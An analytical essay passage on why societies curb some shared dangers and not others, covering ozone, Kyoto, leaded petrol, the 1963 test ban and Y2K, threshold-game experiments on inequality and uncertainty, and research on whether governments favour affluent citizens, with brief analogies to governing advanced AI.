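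Sunstein disagrees that ozone was a standard prisoner's dilemma, because many countries cut their emissions earlier and further than the treaty required. The two accounts can both be right if they describe different countries. The United States had reason to act whatever others did, while India needed a trade threat and a payment.

Almost every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and the ozone layer is recovering, though slowly and unevenly. The UN weather agency WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 Antarctic hole as one of the weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) attributes its size to unusual weather. Scientists still expect the layer to recover later this century.

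### Why the climate treaties did worse

Kyoto had almost none of these mechanisms. It set five-year emissions limits for richer countries but none for developing ones, and it had no real penalty for exceeding them. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to agree to its own next limit, so it could demand a generous one or leave. Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), also by Barrett, gives Canada as an example. Its government had promised a 6% cut from 1990 levels, expected to miss its target by about 29%, and was already talking about the next agreement. Canada left Kyoto in 2011.

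Climate negotiators could not simply copy the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. A customs officer can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but almost every product takes energy to make, and two identical products can cause very different emissions during manufacture. Barrett thinks blunt trade penalties might start a trade war.

Magraw (2008), replying to Sunstein, stresses that a far wider range of activities causes climate change than ozone depletion, and that the remedies require much deeper changes. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* likewise treats ozone depletion as an easier problem than its global scale suggests, because the harm was easy to explain, scientists agreed and substitutes were available.

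Sunstein's Kyoto figures also have a weakness as an explanation for the treaty's failure. The benefits were tiny partly because the treaty required so little. By one prominent estimate, it would have reduced warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. A treaty that bound China and India might have benefited Americans far more, so the figures reflect poor design as well as a harder problem. Estimates of climate damage also varied enormously, and Sunstein reports one that put eventual losses at 5–20% of world output.

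The 2015 Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target and has no penalties. The United States has joined it twice and left it twice. Meanwhile, the price of solar panels has fallen so far that many countries install them for reasons that have little to do with a treaty. If the cost of a substitute matters as much as the ozone case suggests, cheap solar power may do more for the climate than Kyoto did.

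### Fifty years of leaded petrol

Thomas Midgley, the General Motors engineer who led the development of CFCs, had earlier discovered that a lead compound stops car engines from knocking. In 1924 five workers died and dozens went to hospital, some with convulsions, after making the additive at a Standard Oil refinery, in what staff had nicknamed the "looney gas building".

At a government conference in 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson and the physician Alice Hamilton warned that exhaust fumes could slowly poison the wider public. An official committee studied drivers and garage workers for a few months and found no good grounds for a ban. It recommended further research at public expense, but Congress did not fund it.

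For about forty years, much of the American research on lead and health came from Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory at the University of Cincinnati received money from the companies that made and sold the lead additive for gasoline. Kehoe argued that the body naturally takes in and gets rid of lead, and that lead does harm only above a level most people never reach. He also put the burden of proof on his critics, who had little data of their own. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried perhaps a hundred times the natural amount of lead, which would mean Kehoe was wrong to treat typical levels as natural.

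Leaded petrol was curbed mainly because of rules on other pollutants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required steep cuts in carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel from new cars, and carmakers met the standard with catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so from July 1974 the government required larger petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel. General Motors, which had helped create the leaded petrol business and sold its share in 1962, now needed unleaded petrol for its cars.

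In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol to protect public health. Manufacturers sued, but the agency won in 1976. Blood tests then showed lead levels falling along with sales of leaded petrol, which made the harm much harder to deny. The United States did not ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996.

Leaded petrol suggests that exposing the powerful to a danger is not enough to bring action. Oil executives, senators and their children could breathe less of the lead by moving to a leafier street, but they couldn't escape it entirely. The damage was hard to see, since a child who loses a few IQ points looks like any other child. As with the Thames, people respond to the danger they believe they face, and the companies that sold leaded petrol strongly influenced what people believed.

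Poorer countries mostly stopped using leaded petrol later. Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline* reports that most of Africa had phased it out by 2006 and most of Asia-Pacific by 2007, after the UN Environment Programme began a campaign in 2002. The last country to stop was Algeria, whose state oil company had planned to keep selling leaded petrol until the end of 2021 but ran out of stock by July.

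### Fallout in children's teeth

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific exploded with nearly twice the expected force and dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Radiation contributed to the death of one crew member. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, denied that fallout harmed health, although its own studies had raised concerns about radioactive strontium in food.

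The body treats strontium-90 like calcium and stores it in bones and teeth. Scientists and volunteers in St. Louis asked families to send in baby teeth, and researchers eventually collected more than 300,000, according to *Strontium-90 in baby teeth as a basis for estimating U.S. cancer deaths* (2023). The Missouri Encyclopedia reports that strontium-90 in children rose thirtyfold between 1951 and 1963.

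Its further suggestion that the survey probably helped persuade President Eisenhower to halt tests is doubtful, because the three powers stopped testing in November 1958 and the survey began collecting teeth only that December. The survey's findings could have mattered only later, under President Kennedy, who spoke in July 1963 of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones" (quoted in PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage*).

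The historian Lawrence Wittner gives public protest much of the credit for the 1958 halt to nuclear testing and for the test ban treaty, according to a Wilson Center summary of his work. Eisenhower complained that testing was "not evil" but that people had come to believe it was, according to History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored*. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, Kennedy waited months before resuming American tests in the atmosphere. Documents collected by Burr and Montford support part of Wittner's account, showing that as early as 1954 Eisenhower worried that the world saw Americans as "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers".

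But the same documents show that leaders had other reasons to want a ban, quite different from the protesters' reasons. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and China worried him most. Soviet leaders feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. In 1958 a panel of American scientists pointed out that a ban would preserve the United States' technical lead.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave the talks new urgency. Wittner's *Looking Back* describes how Norman Cousins, a private citizen and antinuclear campaigner, then helped bring the treaty about. Kennedy had asked Cousins to assure the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that he wanted a treaty. Yet fear of war did not resolve the main dispute, over inspections. The Americans had reduced their demand from 20 visits a year to perhaps five or six, and the Soviets offered two or three. Khrushchev later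 admitted that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

In August 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space. They could not agree on banning underground tests, so the treaty allowed them. The United States had made a similar offer in 1959, but Khrushchev did not accept the idea until 1963. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition could have led the Senate to reject the treaty, accepted it on conditions that included continued testing. The weapons laboratories were therefore able to continue their work, although each test cost them more.

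After the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the average amount of strontium-90 in baby teeth halved within four years, according to PeaceVoice. France and China never signed, and China kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980. The treaty was a success for public health but did little to slow the arms race, the danger the Cuban missile crisis had exposed.

### The bug with a date

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved expensive computer memory by storing years as two digits. Their software could treat 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate interest, pensions or expiry dates. The computer scientist Robert Bemer warned of this in print in the 1970s. Although the deadline was fixed, most organisations did little until the mid-1990s, partly because they expected to replace their old software before 2000.

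Then they spent heavily, about $100 billion in the United States alone, according to the US Department of Commerce. Most of this work needed no treaty and little law, because a bank that ignored the fault risked losing track of its own accounts. It therefore had much less reason to free-ride than a country deciding whether to cut CFCs. Governments worked on the problems that firms shared. American regulators required listed companies to disclose their progress, and a 1998 law gave firms some legal protection when they shared information about faults and repairs.

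Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. An American ground station temporarily could not process data from spy satellites, and a faulty computer in Sheffield, England, gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome.

People have argued ever since about whether the money was well spent. The economist John Quiggin thinks much of it was not, because countries and small organisations that had done little fared about as well as those that had done a lot. Defenders of the spending answer that the countries that did little relied less on old custom-built software and received programs that suppliers had already repaired for customers elsewhere. Both may be right, since the repairs to banks and power companies could have been necessary even if the effort to check every machine was not. Successful prevention is hard to judge because the disaster that would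 have justified the cost never happens.

### Too many explanations for four cases

Powerful people were exposed to all four dangers, so their exposure cannot explain why one took nine years to deal with and another took fifty. Visible victims don't explain the difference either. Leaded petrol killed workers in 1924 but stayed on sale, whereas Americans gave up CFC sprays and fixed the year-2000 computer fault before anyone could point to a victim, though the year-2000 fault was the only one of the four dangers with a deadline.

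Dangers seem to be curbed earlier when the people able to block a remedy can accept it. The availability of a cheap substitute seems to explain the timing less well, because leaded petrol had one. General Motors researchers knew in the 1920s that alcohol also stopped engines from knocking, but it offered the company much less profit because anybody could make it. By contrast, DuPont could sell the replacement for CFCs, General Motors later needed unleaded petrol, and the weapons laboratories could go on testing underground. The organisations that paid to fix the year-2000 fault were protecting themselves. Fossil fuel companies have mostly had no remedy they could accept so easily.

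If this is right, it is discouraging for AI, at least for now. Frontier AI companies have no safer product that would earn them as much as the race does, though some might still support a rule that hurt their rivals more than it hurt them.

This explanation has its own weakness, because it was devised after the cases were known. Four factors that can each be present or absent make sixteen combinations, and four cases can cover at most a quarter of them, so almost any thoughtful reader could find a pattern that fits. Sunstein similarly warns against drawing general conclusions from Montreal and Kyoto, which are only two data points.

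The choice of cases can also determine the answer. A list made up only of successes in which the danger reached powerful people, such as the Great Stink, the ozone hole and the test ban, cannot show that the powerful act only when they are exposed. Testing that claim requires looking at dangers that did not reach them and checking whether anybody acted. The 1997 treaty against landmines is one such case, since few politicians in the countries that led the negotiations had reason to fear stepping on a mine. The United States, Russia and China, which wanted to keep the option of using landmines, did not join.

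Showing that a danger will be curbed if it reaches powerful people requires looking for dangers that reached them and went unaddressed, as leaded petrol did for half a century. Whether a response looks early or late also depends partly on the dates chosen. Counting from 1974, the world took 13 years to agree to curb CFCs, but the United States took only four to ban them in most sprays. For climate change, the count could start in 1896, when a scientist first estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide, or in 1988, when the United Nations took up the issue.

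A fairer test would start from a list of dangers that experts drew up before anyone knew how each would turn out. That list would include false alarms as well as hazards that engineers fixed so early that nobody wrote a history of them.

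## Does inequality make groups worse at averting a shared danger?

Experiments avoid picking cases by their outcome, because researchers set up the danger themselves and count every group that fails. In one type of experiment, small groups play for real money and lose it if they do too little to prevent a "catastrophe". Most of the researchers had climate change in mind, but the rules fit any danger that a group can avert only if its members contribute enough in total.

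Milinski and colleagues (2008) introduced the original game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Students in groups of six received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it did not, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing that money, depending on the version. Either way, they did not get back the money in the account, which was meant to pay for a newspaper advertisement about the climate.

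A fair share of the target is €20, which leaves a player with €20. The alternative is to pay nothing in a group that fails, and take the gamble:

| Chance of loss if the group fails | Left after paying a fair share | Average left after paying nothing | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

In the 10% version, a group that gave nothing would on average end up richer than one that reached the target, so falling short was not really a failure of cooperation. The 90% version is more worrying because half the groups still fell short, even though players stood to keep five times as much if their group succeeded.

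Part of the reason is that paying makes sense only if others pay. A player whose group cannot reach €120 does best to give nothing. But if a player's money would complete the target, it is worth paying up to €36, because giving nothing would leave them with €4 on average. This makes the 90% version a kind of assurance game. At 50%, a player has no reason to pay more than €20, so the group can reach €120 only if all six pay exactly that. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) prove in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* that below 50% no stable outcome reaches the target.

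Many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10% or lower, but the 10% version of the game is not a forecast for AI, because the fair share in the game took half of everything a player owned. Someone who cares only about average winnings would pay up to 5% of their money to remove a 5% chance of losing all of it. Testing and safety research would probably cost the world much less than that. People might lose more from a long halt to AI development, depending on what they think AI would otherwise bring them.

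### Rich and poor players

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues ran the 50% version with 240 students in Germany, but a computer made the first three rounds of contributions. In equal groups, it took €2 a round from everyone. In unequal groups, it took €4 a round from three "poor" players, leaving them €28 each, and nothing from three "rich" players, who still had €40 each. Either way, the account then held €36 and the group needed another €84.

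If everyone paid €14 of that, rich players would finish with €26 and poor players with €14. But a poor player could also expect €14 on average by paying nothing and letting the group fail, so poor players had no financial reason to accept an even split. They would do better if the rich paid €20 each and the poor paid €8, which would leave everyone with €20. Any rich share between €14 and €20 left both sides at least as well off as they would be, on average, if they paid nothing and the group failed.

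Some groups could also announce twice during the game how much they planned to give. These pledges were not binding.

| Groups that reached the target | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal start | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The drop from five to two is weak evidence by itself that inequality hurts cooperation, though it is often quoted as proof. With ten groups of each kind, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. The evidence that pledges helped unequal groups is somewhat stronger, but still falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

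The behaviour inside the groups is more informative. In unequal groups that succeeded, the rich made up for their late start, so rich and poor players each contributed about €20 in total. In unequal groups that failed, the poor gave about €18 and the rich about €13. In the first round that players controlled, rich players gave an average of €3.17 in groups that later succeeded and €2.06 in groups that failed. Tavoni and colleagues call this early giving decisive. It may have been, but the generous rich players could also have happened to be in groups that would have cooperated anyway. Afterwards, 90% of the poor and 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should contribute more.

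This experiment also gave the poor players a grievance, because they had already paid and the rich had not. That is a reasonable picture of climate change, where rich countries did most of the early polluting, but it makes the effect of wealth alone hard to isolate.

*The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) tested the effect of unequal wealth more cleanly, with over 1,600 participants. In some of the games, two players split 48 tokens a round, either 24–24 or 36–12, and both earned a reward if their joint contributions reached a threshold. Pairs with unequal tokens reached the threshold less often and earned less in total.

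Their explanation is that inequality gives people two ideas of what is fair. Suppose the 36–12 pair needs 24 tokens. The richer player may think each should give 12. That would leave the poorer player with nothing, so the poorer player may think each should give half of what they have, which is 18 and 6. If each follows the rule that suits them, they give 12 and 6 and miss the target. If each follows the other's rule, they give 18 and 12 and waste 6 tokens.

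Pairs struggled with this most in the early rounds and then improved, but groups of four kept struggling. States negotiating a limit on AI development would face the same kind of disagreement, and they might not get twenty rounds to resolve it. A country with most of the world's AI chips might offer to give up as many as its rival does, while the rival wants both to give up the same percentage.

Other work broadly agrees that unequal wealth makes coordination harder, though not on how much the size of the gap matters. *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations*, another threshold experiment, found that it made little difference whether one player had two or three times the other's tokens. But *Fairness views and cooperation under varying levels of economic inequality*, which calls the experimental evidence mixed, cites a study where only strongly unequal groups gave significantly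 less. A group can also avert a danger while its poorer members contribute more than their fair share. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, in which players started with between €20 and €60, reports that effort was unfairly shared, and *When Fairness Is Not Enough* describes poor players contributing disproportionately.

### When unequal wealth helps

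*Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) makes the best experimental case for inequality. Its game had no target to reach, and every contribution helped a little. The researchers paired 436 people online for at least 20 rounds and gave each pair 100 tokens a round. They multiplied each player's contribution by that player's productivity multiplier, then split the result equally between the two players. With a multiplier of 1.6, a player who contributed one token got 0.8 back, and so did the partner.

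| Tokens | Multipliers | Share of tokens contributed | Gain over starting tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 49.0% | 29.4% |
| 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 (richer player more productive) | 73.5% | 55.1% |
| 75 and 25 | 1.3 and 1.9 (richer player less productive) | 45.5% | 23.1% |

When both players were equally productive, unequal wealth cut contributions by about a third. When the richer player was also the more productive one, the pair did better than in any other version. This was because the more productive player held more of the tokens; the players gave about the same share of their tokens as players with 50 each.

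The rules explain why productivity matters so much. A rich player with a multiplier of 1.9 who gives all 75 tokens loses only 3.75 and gets 16.25 from the poorer partner's 25 tokens, so full cooperation leaves the rich player better off. If the rich player's multiplier is 1.3, the rich player loses 26.25 by giving everything and gets only 23.75 from the partner's tokens, so the rich player is better off if neither of them gives anything.

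Extreme inequality rules out full cooperation for a similar reason. With multipliers of 1.6 and a 90–10 split, the rich player loses 18 by giving everything and can get at most 8 from the partner. The poor player has too little to offer for the threat of withholding it to work. Hauser and colleagues prove that games of this type always have a level of inequality beyond which full cooperation is impossible.

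Wang and colleagues replicated these findings with different participants and in groups of four. But in their threshold games, unequal wealth reduced the total payoff even when the richer player was the more productive. In many of those pairs, the richer player paid for the whole threshold alone, which fits part of Olson's theory.

AI safety research is closer to the game without a threshold, because each useful result helps somewhat whatever others do. The companies with the most computing power and the best access to frontier models may also be the most productive at this research, so concentration could make everyone safer if they spent their money on it. Halting the development of a dangerous kind of system is closer to the threshold game. Concentration could hinder an agreement to stop, because one large developer that carries on can undo the restraint of all the others.

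### Not knowing where the danger begins

In the games described so far, players knew exactly how much their group had to contribute to avert the loss. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when they don't, using 400 students in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten poker chips that cost €0.10 each and ten more that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05, but if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Players proposed a target and pledged an amount, then contributed once.

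When everyone knew both the threshold and the loss, eight of ten groups avoided the catastrophe. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, none did, and groups that faced both kinds of uncertainty did no better.

Uncertainty about the damage did not matter because even the smallest loss, €10, was more than the €6 cost of a fair share of 15 chips. Uncertainty about the threshold, however, changed the value of each chip. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have given 135 chips, the last player's chips determine whether everybody loses €15. But if the threshold may lie anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. An expensive chip then costs €1 but is worth only €0.20 to its buyer (€0.15 from the lower risk plus the usual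 €0.05), while it is worth €2 to all ten players together, so the assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma.

When players knew the threshold, 98% gave at least what they had pledged, but when they didn't, groups proposed 166 chips on average, pledged about 158 and gave 77. Tavoni and colleagues had found that pledges helped, but here players used them mainly to get others to contribute.

By the same arithmetic, a player should be willing to buy expensive chips only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than about 15.8 chips, which is €15 divided by the €0.95 that a chip costs after its guaranteed return. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction:

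| Possible threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results for 150 and 100–200 should not count as a separate confirmation, because they match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same groups. The collapse between the second and third rows is new, and it occurs where the theory predicts.

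A replication by Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, found a milder effect. It had 240 people in Australia play over ten rounds, so that players could see whether others were paying. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe on average. Groups told that it could be anything from $0 to $240 had a 42% chance, which was far better than in the single-round games, where groups were nearly certain to fail.

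Some groups received an unexpected warning halfway through that narrowed the range of amounts they might need to give. Narrowing it to $84–$156 did not help, and those groups had a 38% chance of averting the danger. Narrowing it to $108–$132 raised the chance to 61%, although with so few groups this could be luck. Only a fifth of the groups with the narrower range gave the full $132 that would have made them safe, which would have cost each player $2 more than a fair share of $120.

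AI developers know much less than these players did. Nobody knows what level of capability would let a system escape human control, or whether there is a single such level. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to define common thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It proposes a minimum threshold for cyber risk but acknowledges important uncertainties about the numbers, and it describes the data on biological risk as even scarcer. If the experiments are a guide, a company deciding whether to delay one more model would reason like the buyer of an expensive chip, because the delay would cost it a lot and only slightly lower a risk that everyone shares.

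One reason to be less gloomy is that a law can set a clear threshold even when nobody knows where the danger begins. If a certain kind of training is banned without a licence, everyone knows what will be penalised. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this sort of enforcement, modelled on the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

The other reason is the size of the loss. With a range of 100 chips, the theory predicts that groups could cooperate again if each player stood to lose €95 instead of €15. The experiment couldn't test that, because each player had only €31. Extinction would be a far bigger loss than anything an experimenter can impose. As in the model of Roussel and colleagues, though, leaders would have to believe in that loss, whereas the students learned of theirs from the instructions.

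### What the games leave out

The sums were small. Hurlstone and colleagues paid out about $20 per person, and participants in the Hauser experiment earned an average bonus of $1.70. Most of the other players were students, in groups of two to ten. The mathematician Christian Hilbe, who worked on both the Hauser and Wang experiments, told Nautilus that "by solving the simple model, we don't solve the climate change problem".

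Replacing students with AI models would make larger experiments cheap, but the models are poor substitutes so far. Huynh and colleagues had five language models play Milinski's game. Four gave roughly a fair share at every level of risk above zero, and four gave money even when there was no risk. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they contained two hints at an equal split. Telling the models that only their own payout mattered reduced giving at zero risk in most cases, but only one model then switched from giving little at low risk to giving a fair share at high risk. Groups also often missed their target when models that gave exact fair shares played alongside one that stopped giving in the last round.

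Equal exposure is a more serious limitation for the question of concentrated power. When a group failed, its rich members faced the same chance of losing their savings as the poor, and they had more to lose. They could not escape the danger, as wealthy families did during the cholera epidemics by moving to cleaner districts. These experiments therefore cannot show whether the rich act only when a danger threatens them too. If rich players could have bought their way out, inequality might well have done more damage.

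Unlike frontier AI companies, the players also could not profit from the danger. At worst, a player could keep their own money. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that talking helped cooperative players persevere but did not sway true free riders. A player who was paid for every round in which the group fell short would presumably be even harder to persuade.

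The games may make collective action look harder than it is in one respect, because the groups could not vote to make everyone contribute. A compulsory contribution would have solved nearly every version. The players could not change the rules in any other way, and the rich had no means of blocking a vote on compulsory contributions. Hauser and colleagues warn that better-off people may be able to corrupt institutions that punish free riders.

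## Do elected governments follow the public or the wealthy?

Unlike the players in those experiments, citizens of a democracy can vote to make everyone contribute, but this helps only if elected politicians do roughly what most voters want. Political scientists use the term "responsiveness" for the link between what a group of citizens wants and what the government does.

Researchers measure this using old opinion polls that asked whether people favoured a specific policy change, such as a cut in health spending. They estimate how much support the change had at different income levels, then check whether the government adopted it. If changes that the rich favour pass more often than changes they oppose, and the views of the poor don't affect what passes, the government appears to respond only to the rich.

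The best-known study of this kind is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. It covers 1,779 possible policy changes that pollsters asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, and records whether each happened within four years. It compares the views of people in the middle of the income distribution with those of people at the 90th percentile, who earn more than nine in ten Americans, and also includes the positions of 43 interest groups.

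| | Each considered alone | All three considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

These coefficients measure how strongly a policy's chances of being adopted rise with each group's support, and zero means no connection. In the first column, the views of average citizens seem to matter. The second column in effect compares policies that had the same level of support from the affluent and the same level from interest groups. Among those policies, what average citizens wanted made almost no difference.

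Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence", and newspapers called the United States an oligarchy. But the preferences of average citizens, the affluent and interest groups together explained only about 7% of the variation in which policies passed, so even the affluent were far from deciding every outcome.

### Who wins when the middle and the affluent disagree

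Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When do the Rich Win?*, used the same data to compare how often middle earners and affluent people got their way when they disagreed. Majorities of the two groups agreed on 89.6% of the policies. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times (53%) and middle earners 87 times (47%), a gap small enough to be due to chance.

| | Policies | Passed |
|---|---|---|
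| Affluent in favour, middle opposed | 107 | 40 (37%) |
| Middle in favour, affluent opposed | 78 | 20 (26%) |

The affluent were somewhat better at getting changes they wanted. These included tax cuts, but also wider access to the abortion pill RU-486, which most middle earners opposed.

The two studies can both be right because they count different things. Much of the pattern that Gilens and Page found comes from policies on which majorities of affluent and middle-income people agreed but one group was more supportive. According to figures from Branham and colleagues, 44% of the changes that both majorities favoured passed when the affluent were more supportive, compared with 35% when middle-income people were.

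In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (2015), Gilens answered similar criticism by arguing that getting what you want is not the same as having influence. Middle earners may often get the policies they like only because richer people want the same ones. This is a fair point, and it also applies to the 47% win rate. If politicians ignored both groups and tossed a coin, each would win about half of the disagreements. The win rate therefore does not show that the middle has influence, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the affluent dominate.

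Researchers have also disputed the near-zero coefficient for average citizens. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, Bashir (2015) simulated a world where average citizens had a true coefficient of 0.41, more than half that of the affluent. Gilens and Page's method still appeared to find essentially no influence for average citizens in over 20% of the simulations. Gilens reran the code and found that Bashir had kept only about 5% of the simulated datasets, those in which average citizens looked unusually weak. Without this filter and another step that shrank the coefficients, the misleading result appeared less than 1% of the time. Gilens seems to have won that argument, but a more serious objection came in 2026.

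### How a pattern can disappear

In earlier work, Gilens looked only at policies where support differed by more than 10 percentage points between income groups. Support from the poor had no connection with which of these policies passed. Restricting the sample this way seems sensible, because policies that all groups support equally are no help in finding out whose views count.

Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness*, argues that this result comes from Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that exists in each part of a dataset disappears when the parts are combined. This invented example has 200 policies:

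| | 30% of the poor in favour | 60% of the poor in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent keener than the poor | 32 of 80 passed (40%) | 15 of 30 passed (50%) |
| Poor keener than the affluent | 4 of 20 passed (20%) | 21 of 70 passed (30%) |
| All policies | 36 of 100 passed (36%) | 36 of 100 passed (36%) |

In each of the first two rows, a policy passes more often when more poor people support it. In the bottom row, their support seems to make no difference, because the policies with little support from the poor are mostly ones the affluent prefer, and those pass more often.

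The real data show a similar pattern. When Enns accounted for which group supported a policy more, the coefficient for the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.33, while the one for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31. Enns also applied Gilens's method to a simulated world in which both groups had equal influence, and the results wrongly indicated that only the affluent had any.

But this does not prove that politicians listen to the poor. In another simulation, only the affluent had influence, yet the corrected method still attributed some influence to the poor because the two groups' views were so similar. The 2014 study used a different method, which adjusts for errors that affect the survey answers of both income groups. Enns finds that the study's results depend heavily on the size of this adjustment, which nobody can know exactly. This evidence does not prove that average citizens have no influence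 or that all income groups have equal influence.

The data are better suited to comparing the public as a whole with organised interests, because their views overlap much less. Enns puts the coefficient at 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups such as trade unions. These figures are on a different scale from the earlier ones. The difference between the public and business groups could be due to chance, but the views of both clearly predict what passes.

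One advantage for policies that the affluent prefer remains after the correction. With equal support from the poor, a policy had about three times the odds of passing if the affluent supported it more than the poor did. In the blog post *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated...”?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) asked Enns whether this was close to what most people had already taken from Gilens's work. Enns doubted that it was a real advantage, since it also raised the chances of policies that most affluent people opposed. For example, a cut in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, counted as a policy the affluent preferred because 17% of them supported it, compared with 6% of the poor.

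Policy may match the preferences of the affluent because they happen to agree with a more powerful group, such as organised business, politicians themselves or the very rich. The 90th income percentile is a poor proxy for the very rich. In 2022 it was a family income of just over $155,000, which Enns notes two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. Gilens and Page suspected that multimillionaires and billionaires exerted much of the influence they had measured, but they could not test this with their data. The owners of frontier AI companies belong to this unmeasured group.

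### Is it only the United States?

Governments may favour the affluent even in countries without America's expensive elections and unusually unequal incomes. *Unequal responsiveness and government partisanship in northwest Europe* reports that researchers who repeated Gilens's study also found a bias towards the affluent in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. But they may have repeated the flaw in his method, since Enns names Dutch and Norwegian researchers among those who relied on the same gaps in support.

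*The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2023) compared public opinion on about 3,000 policy proposals with what governments did, and found a small advantage for the rich. The differences between European countries were larger than those between rich and poor people within them, according to PoliticsHome's *The professor will see you now*. Economic inequality, campaign finance rules, union membership and voter turnout did not explain why some countries did better. This is a problem for reformers who want to limit campaign spending, one of the most popular remedies for unequal influence.

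Elkjær and Klitgaard (2021), in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, reviewed 1,163 estimates from 25 studies. The estimates suggest that political outcomes reflect the preferences of the rich better, but results vary considerably by study and statistical model. WealthPol's *What Do We Know About the Link Between Affluence and Political Responsiveness?* lists some exceptions. Two studies suggest that the poor are better represented than the rich on average, and Elkjær and Iversen found that redistribution policies follow the preferences of the middle class most closely.

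The best guess is therefore that the affluent have a modest advantage in shaping ordinary policy, which is little evidence that voters are powerless. But advanced AI may not be an ordinary policy question. A few companies have an enormous amount at stake, and average results for income groups are weak evidence of how governments act in such cases.

### How business gets its way

Money can buy access to politicians. Enns recommends studying influence through field experiments, and cites one that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2015. A campaign group asked congressional offices to meet local supporters who had donated to political campaigns, but told only some of the offices about the donations. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew about the donations. Because the researchers decided at random which offices to tell, this is strong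 evidence that donating increases access.

It is harder to show that donations change how politicians vote, since donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them. Candidates with wealthy backers can also lose, as Gelman notes of Andrew Cuomo in the New York mayoral election. The AI industry now also spends heavily on elections.

The evidence on lobbying is also fairly good, though less direct. The positions of business groups predict policy even after accounting for public opinion, but some groups may back changes that they expect to pass anyway. Bashir points out that a business group and a mass-membership group had roughly equal influence in the 2014 study once Gilens and Page adjusted for the number of each. Business did better overall because it had more groups, as Olson's theory predicts. It had more partly because Gilens and Page had added business groups that they thought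 were missing from their original list.

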